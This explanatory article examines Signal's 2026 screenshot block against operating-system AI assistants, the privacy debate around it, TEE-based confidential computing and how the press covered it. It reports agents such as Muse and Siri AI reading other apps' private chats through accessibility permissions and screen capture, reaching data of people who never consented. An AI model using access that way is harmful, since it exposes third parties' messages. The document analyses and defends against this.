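Also in January 2026, Whittaker gave Bloomberg an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said that encryption was still mathematically sound but that AI systems with a privileged place in the operating system increasingly bypassed it, *CyberInsider* reported.

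By June, Whittaker was criticising a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that the company's Copilot assistant would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to find out who wanted what. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports that Whittaker listed the access this would take, including a credit card, a browser, a home address, a calendar and "my Signal", and called such agents a backdoor. That word usually means a secret way around encryption, so it is a stretch for the person who set up Copilot and would know about its access. It fits better for the relatives in the chat, who might not know that Copilot was following it.

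### What Signal asks for

In November, Whittaker made two demands of Apple, Google and Microsoft. The first is that they give developers an easy, well-documented way to opt an app out of AI access and processing. The opt-out would have to cover screen reading, files, notifications, APIs and other parts of the operating system, while leaving the app's main functions intact. Microsoft's privacy setting for browsers comes closest to what Signal wants, but it affects only Recall.

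The second demand is for better documentation and technical specifications, above all on how agents access and process data. Without them, Signal has to learn by experiment what it is trying to block, and an update could make its findings outdated.

Internet Safety Labs, which publishes safety labels for apps, questions how much transparency can achieve with AI agents. It expects many disclosures, and writes that openness "isn't going to be overly helpful" when software behaves unpredictably. This is a good objection if the aim is to know what an agent will do with a message after reading it. But Signal's narrower question is whether iOS gives Siri AI the screen as text or as an image, and whether it does so before anyone asks. That depends on ordinary software that Apple's engineers could describe.

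Whittaker also calls for tools against third-party agents such as Muse, which she accuses of using accessibility settings as a "skeleton key" to other apps. Meta replies that users grant these permissions themselves. That is a fair answer to the person who installed Muse, as long as the setup screen made clear what the agent could read. It is a weaker defence of an agent built into the operating system, which can gain new abilities through a software update.

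The "cautiously optimistic" tone about Apple and Google comes from talks that neither side has described publicly. Whittaker hopes the talks will lead to standard methods for the whole industry and expects to have more to share soon.

Apple lets developers who connect their apps to Siri AI choose which data it may access and which functions it may use, according to AiSeek's *iOS 27.3 Developer Preview Opens Siri AI Integration to Third-Party Apps* (2026). It is unclear whether declining to connect an app also prevents Siri AI from reading its screen, which is Signal's main concern.

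### The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the AI Now Institute

The EFF came to the issue through a wider encryption campaign, Encrypt It Already. According to the EFF's *Press Releases* (2026), it launched the campaign in January 2026 to push Meta, Apple, Google, Bluesky, Telegram and Ring to adopt encryption features that users had long requested. Among other things, the campaign asked for a way to keep the operating system's AI out of chosen apps.

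In its article on Gemini and the older Apple Intelligence, the EFF asked phone makers for a per-app AI permission, similar to the existing one for location, and a mode in which AI features run only on the device, which Samsung already offered. Like Signal, the EFF also asked for clearer documentation, having found that Apple explained its handling of notifications only in a press release. The article ends by calling for remedies for both users and developers, but it doesn't describe one for developers.

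The EFF has written elsewhere that system-level AI should never have access to encrypted conversations without "opt-in user consent". Excluded Apps doesn't meet that standard, because Siri AI has access until the user removes it. Klosowski still called the list a victory, and it did replace controls that the EFF had found confusing when Siri AI came out. The EFF seems to have accepted a partial gain while still asking for opt-in consent.

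On 24 November, Klosowski presented Signal's block as another step against the problem the campaign had highlighted all year. This supports the block as a practical measure but leaves open whether the EFF would also want developers to have a veto that users couldn't reverse.

The AI Now Institute took part in the Muse tests but has made no known statement on Signal's two demands.

### What confidential computing protects

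Technology companies' answer to the worry about messages leaving the phone is to process them with confidential computing. Whittaker and the EFF both consider this insufficient, for partly different reasons.

A server can store or forward encrypted data without reading it, but it normally needs readable text to summarise a message or answer a question about it. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, techniques for calculating on encrypted data exist, but they are specialised and need a lot of computing power. Apple therefore relies on confidential computing when a request to Siri AI is too demanding for the phone.

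The technology confines the readable text to a trusted execution environment, or TEE, an area of the server that the hardware isolates from everything else. *The Day the Provider* describes the TEE that Meta built for WhatsApp and designed to shut out the server's operating system, the software that manages its virtual machines, and Meta's own administrators.

Users also need some assurance that the isolated area runs the right program. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains the usual method, in which anyone can compare what a server runs with what its operator has published:

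1. The provider publishes its code and a fingerprint of it, a short value that would change if the code did.
2. The server's hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code now running.
3. The user's device checks the certificate. If it is satisfied, it sends the request in encrypted form.
4. The isolated area decrypts the request, runs the AI model and returns the answer.
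5. Public logs preserve the certificates, so an auditor can find out later what ran on a given day.

A server of this kind would give Ben's question about Ana's address protections that an ordinary AI server does not offer. A curious employee could not read the question. If the server keeps nothing, as Apple promises, a hacker who broke in the next day would not find it, and Apple would have no copy to give to the police.

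The protection can still fail. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports several vulnerabilities that undermined WhatsApp's privacy model. The company's auditors found them before the launch, and Meta fixed them all. The result supports the use of outside audits, but also shows that a large company with strong reasons to be careful had made serious mistakes.

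Miller describes a more recent case in which the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI providers, afterwards disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only TEE-based systems. Three providers are a very small sample, and the leak may not have come from inside the protected hardware. Still, a provider's use of TEEs was evidently not enough to remove suspicion. Reuter cites the same research, which advises against putting passwords or other secrets into requests to AI services.

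Users also have to trust whoever makes the chip. As Schneier on Security explains, a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, so users don't have to trust either one with everything. The separation is weaker if one company does both.

The EFF's *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), by Portnoy and Klosowski, appeared four days after Apple released Siri AI. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device. They contrast the mathematical guarantee that end-to-end encryption helps to give with the guarantee of server processing in a TEE, which depends on correct hardware, correct software and honest operation. In its older article, the EFF had also argued that if users cannot control when a text leaves the phone for AI processing, their privacy suffers "whether that's to a “private”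 cloud or not".

*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg's ACLU article on Meta's system, is harsher. It says confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta itself. dkg thinks people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

Whittaker's objection would apply even to a flawless TEE. She writes that confidential computing leaves the provider with the power to decide how much privacy users get, if any. A TEE can stop an Apple employee from reading Ana's message, but it doesn't determine whether Siri AI should have taken the message from Signal. Apple decides that and can change its decision in an update.

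The system that Ang and Jiang announced for Android keeps an assistant's data in an isolated area on the phone, which is meant to protect the data even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. This could greatly reduce the danger from malware, and it avoids the server that worries the EFF. But it protects data that the assistant already has, so a developer who wants to keep messages out of that area needs a different tool.

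A defender of Apple could point out that Signal uses the same technology. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* notes that Signal relies on TEEs for contact discovery, which finds out which of a person's contacts also have Signal. This doesn't contradict Whittaker, who writes only that TEEs are "not a complete solution". Signal also chooses what to send for contact discovery and can explain that choice to its users, whereas Apple chooses what to send with Siri AI.

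Barczentewicz defends the technology more thoroughly in *Trustworthy privacy for AI*, which argues that Apple could safely open its models to outside developers, including the models that run in Private Cloud Compute. On this view, users would face little more risk than they already accept when they give apps access to their data. Avoiding AI also has drawbacks. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, gives the example of someone with a worrying symptom who never asks an assistant about it because they don't feel safe doing so.

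Both points are persuasive when the data belongs to the person asking, but less so for a private chat, where Ben would be accepting a risk on Ana's behalf. Not everyone close to Signal rejects AI assistance. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messenger, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read, according to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026). A person who types a question into Confer decides what to share, and Whittaker thinks operating-system agents take that decision away.

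### Whether users or developers should decide

Signal and the EFF agree that someone should be able to block AI from a private chat. The EFF has mostly asked for device owners to have that power, while Signal asks for developers to have it.

Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* goes further than either. The campaign group proposes a "Dev Ban Signal" that would let developers block agents, which users could not override. It also proposes a "Private Mode" that would let any participant ban agents from a conversation, and wants this to be the default for private chats. The table compares these proposals with existing controls.

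| Control | Who decides | Can the device's owner overrule it? | Do screenshots still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Excluded Apps | The device's owner | Yes | Yes |
| Signal's block | Signal, by default | Yes | No, while the block is on |
| The opt-out Signal asks for | The developer | Signal's post does not specify | Yes, if it leaves normal use intact |
| Dev Ban Signal | The developer | No | Not specified |
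| Private Mode | Any participant in the chat | Not if another participant has banned agents | Not specified |

The case for letting the owner decide is that people want this help. Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) describes users who are delighted with agents that book restaurants and sort through their emails and texts. Cluley (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, supports Signal's concern but grants that some people may find it very convenient for an assistant to read the screen and add an event to their calendar. If a friend sends someone the date of a party, it's hard to see why Signal should decide how they add it to their calendar.

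The argument for letting the developer decide is that the owner's choice affects other people. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises the question of whether users can protect a conversation once the people they write to turn on an assistant. They can't with Excluded Apps, but a developer's default would cover both sides from the start.

An assistant also may not act purely for its user. Tech Policy Press points out that people often treat assistants as personal tools, although the companies that own them control access to the data. If Ben asks Gemini to read Ana's message instead of reading it himself, Google may receive a copy. Someone can believe that Ben has every right to use his phone as he likes and still think that Ana should have a say in whether Gemini reads her message.

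One could object that a developer's veto would take control of a device away from the person who paid for it. The objection is most serious for people with impaired vision who might want an assistant to describe the screen. They would lose more than convenience, and a ban on AI access might not distinguish their use from anyone else's. Signal's present block suggests a compromise, because users can turn it off. If they could also turn off the developer opt-out, Ben would keep control of his device, but Ana would be protected only as long as he left the opt-out on. Fight for the Future's developer ban would protect her more reliably but take that choice away from Ben.

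A veto could also serve commercial interests. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) compares Signal's block with the barriers that Amazon, Walmart and financial institutions are putting up against unauthorised AI bots. A shop with its own assistant could use an opt-out to stop other assistants from comparing its prices, and give privacy as the reason. Operating system makers might also be tempted to apply the opt-out to rival assistants and exempt their own.

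A rule that treats all assistants alike would prevent that last kind of abuse, but the shop could still use the opt-out to block every assistant except the one inside its own app. Limiting the opt-out to messengers and other apps with sensitive content would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which apps qualify. On a phone, that would probably be Apple or Google, just as Microsoft decided which apps could use its privacy setting for Recall.

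## How users, the press and the companies reacted

People who had not read Whittaker's post learned about the block from the app itself or from the press, which covered it widely in the last ten days of November 2026. The articles agreed on Signal's motive but differed on whether Android phones block screenshots by default and on how fully they covered the block's gaps.

### How accurately the press described the block

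In the main text of her post, Whittaker uses "by default" only for the earlier block on Windows. For phones, she writes that Signal prevents screenshots on iOS 27 and, on Android, when an assistant tries to capture the screen, and that people who want screenshots can disable the protection. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the phone protection is already on for everyone.

*Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* (Starks, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Signal would block screenshots by default on both systems. It mentioned the Android condition only in a quotation from Whittaker and did not explain it. *Signal blocks screenshots to stop AI agents reading chats* (Kitson, 2026), based on copy from the news agency DPA, omitted the condition.

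Kitson also tells Android users to look for Screen security in their privacy settings. The article presents the setting as new, but it is older and normally stays off until Signal detects an assistant. Users who follow these directions might find it off and think the update failed. Readers who don't check might assume that Signal is protecting their phone even if it cannot detect assistants there.

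Other writers explained the difference between the iPhone and Android solutions well. *Signal stänger ute Siri och Gemini* (Colliander, 2026) covers it for Swedish readers in a separate passage. Rudra said explicitly that not every Android phone gets the protection. Levytam avoided the problem by writing only about iPhones.

The table compares nine articles on the two points.

| Article | Date in November | Does it explain the Android condition? | Does it report that the protection has gaps? |
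|---|---|---|---|
| Keverenge | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Starks | 20 | Only in a quotation | No |
| SC Media | 20 | No | In part: it mentions a lack of tools, particularly on macOS |
| Pogorelec | 23 | Yes | Yes |
| Smalley | 23 | Briefly, after an opening that suggests otherwise | Yes |
| Colliander | 23 | Yes | Yes |
| Cluley | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Kitson | 24 | No | No |
| Rudra | 26 | Yes | Yes |

Starks, SC Media and Smalley all write for readers who follow computer security, so specialist knowledge doesn't explain the pattern. The coverage also didn't simply improve with time, since Keverenge had the details right on the first day and Kitson's article appeared four days later.

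More press reports mentioned the block's gaps than clearly explained the condition that applies on Android. Shanklin's article for Engadget has "by default" in its headline and calls the fix incomplete in its summary. The Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle has "incomplete" above its picture and a caption about restrictions that are on by default. Someone who read only these lines would know that the block had limits but would probably misunderstand how it works on Android.

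Smalley reports that Whittaker wants an easy way for users to opt out of AI access, but Signal's post asks for a way for developers to opt out. Apple already gives users such a control, so Smalley's version makes Signal's demand look partly met. Smalley also writes that Muse "broke into" Signal conversations, but in the Reuters test Muse used permissions on the device. TechSpot describes the block as temporary until better tools arrive. That is a reasonable guess about Signal's plans, but the main text of the post doesn't promise to remove the block.

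Colliander includes two details that most of the other articles omit. Signal calls Apple's screen-protection tools for the Mac a minefield of baffling decisions, which is much blunter than anything in the main text of Whittaker's post. Colliander also reports that Apple's new Siri uses a special version of Google's Gemini, for which Apple pays Google billions, so the two assistants that Signal blocks share some technology. That alone does not mean that Google receives what Siri AI reads.

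Keverenge notes that Google began letting Gemini operate Macs the day before Signal's announcement. A Mac owner who has added Signal to Excluded Apps would need to check Gemini's permissions separately.

### What Apple, Google and Microsoft told reporters

Apple, Google and Microsoft said almost nothing in public. Starks asked all three for comment on 20 November and got no immediate response. By 23 November, Google and Microsoft had declined to comment to Smalley, while Apple had not immediately responded. TechSpot wrote on 25 November that all three had declined to comment on Signal's claims. Its article draws on reporting by Politico, so Apple may have told Politico, but not Smalley, that it would not comment.

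None of these articles contains a denial from the companies or a reply to Signal's request for a developer opt-out. Whittaker writes that Google and Apple are in talks with Signal, and companies often avoid public comment during negotiations. Signal had also published no test of Siri AI or Gemini for them to dispute. For these reasons, their silence should not be read as an admission. Meta answered Reuters in some detail when it was faced with a test and the words of its own employees.

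The silence does leave users without facts that only the companies can supply, such as how Siri AI captures the screen.

### Campaigners and a regulator

Signal's Udbhav Tiwari went further in the press than Whittaker had in the post. According to TechSpot, Tiwari told Politico that the ability of billions of devices to spy permanently on their users "makes the Edward Snowden revelations look like a joke". Snowden's documents, published in 2013, revealed mass surveillance that the US government was already carrying out, while Tiwari was describing something that devices could do.

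Tiwari's other warning is easier to support. Governments could ask technology companies for data their agents have collected, instead of breaking encryption or putting malware on anyone's phone. How much they could get depends on what each company keeps.

TechSpot also quotes two European campaigners. Gus Hosein, who runs Privacy International, argues that phones now have safeguards that keep a thief from getting at the owner's whole life, and that people undo them by giving agents access. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital rights group EDRi, wants "serious limits" on what agents can access. She fears that operating system makers will decide how much privacy users may have, even when users deliberately choose a private app. Whittaker objects to confidential computing on similar grounds.

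In Britain, where Meta has launched Muse, the Information Commissioner's Office warned in October that AI agents "may amplify and accelerate risks" to consumers. TechSpot reports that Meta has since agreed to a voluntary scheme for monitoring Muse and reporting to the regulator. The scheme does not cover Siri AI or Gemini. The office's planned guidance on how privacy law applies to agents could matter more to Signal users, because regulators are paying particular attention to data about people who have never used the agent. Signal users can be in that position when a contact's assistant reads their messages.

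### What is known about users' opinions

It is not known whether most Signal users welcome the block. There is no known survey on the question, and no figures show how many people have turned the block off. Starks, Smalley, Colliander and Kitson quote no ordinary users.

The first-hand opinions in the coverage come from technology writers. Cluley credits Signal for publicly trying to solve a problem that any app with sensitive information faces, but warns of "repercussions" for iPhone owners who sometimes take screenshots for innocent reasons. Rudra was struck most by how little control an app has, since the result depends on each person's phone, software version and settings. None of the nine articles reports a fault in the block, and Pogorelec's one screenshot came out as Signal intended.

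These writers know more about phones than most Signal users and may mind the extra settings less. Public comments have a different bias, because people choose whether to post them. Someone who has just lost a screenshot has a stronger reason to write than someone who never noticed the change. The site also affects who comments. Rudra's article appeared on It's FOSS, a site about Linux and other open-source software, whose readers are probably more interested in privacy than the average phone owner.

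Such comments can still reveal problems. If a user reports on GitHub, where Signal publishes its code, that Gemini can read a chat on a particular phone model with Screen security on, someone else with that model can repeat the test. If the result is the same, Signal has a fault to fix, even if only one person complained. Fifty complaints about lost screenshots would show that the block inconveniences some of Signal's millions of users, but not how many.

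A count of people who had turned the block off would also need to separate iPhone owners who paused the setting for ten minutes from those who switched it off for good. On Android, it would need to exclude people for whom the block had never been on.

### The practical cost of losing screenshots

Cluley mentions losing the ability to take screenshots as a drawback only for iPhone owners, but Android users lose it too once Signal detects an assistant.

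The ten-minute pause works well for an occasional screenshot, such as one of a recipe or an address, and takes a few taps on an iPhone. A person who doesn't use Siri during the pause should expose very little. Turning the setting off permanently allows the same screenshot but puts contacts at much greater risk.

People who regularly take screenshots of group chats to record decisions for work would have to pause the block each time, and may decide to leave it off. They could copy the text into a document instead, but that may lose the names and times that make a record convincing. On an iPhone, they would probably do better to rely on Excluded Apps instead of Signal's block.

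The block could cause the most serious problems for someone collecting evidence of threats or harassment. If the sender has set messages to disappear, the recipient may have only a short time to save them. An iPhone owner learns at once that a screenshot has failed, but many Android phones give no warning, so a person might save several blank images and discover this only when the messages are gone.

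Anyone in that situation should check the first image before relying on the rest. They could also photograph the screen with a second phone. If they have already linked Signal to a Mac, they can take ordinary screenshots there because the Mac app lacks the block, though this gap is a weakness against AI agents.

The block also makes bugs in Signal slightly harder to report, because users have to pause the protection before they can take a screenshot of a garbled chat or a broken menu.

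### Other apps

Cluley writes that the problem is not unique to Signal, and Keverenge asks readers to consider what it could mean for banking, healthcare and workplace apps. Neither names another messenger that has taken the same step, and none of the other articles in the table mentions a similar block in WhatsApp, Threema, Wire or Element. This is weak evidence about what those apps do, since a messenger can offer a screenshot block without announcing it as a measure against AI.

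Most companies that have publicly acted against AI agents in 2026 wanted to stop unauthorised agents from using their services, whereas Signal wants to keep an assistant on the user's own phone from reading the screen. The Record reported on 12 November that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents. SC Media compares Signal with shops and banks, which also want to keep unauthorised agents off their services.

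The closest existing protection is the screenshot block in many banking apps on Android. It inconveniences customers less than Signal's does, because they rarely need a picture of a card number, while people often take screenshots of chats. A messenger that copied Signal would face the same complaints, and one whose users care less about privacy might reasonably prefer to wait for Apple and Google to offer a narrower tool.
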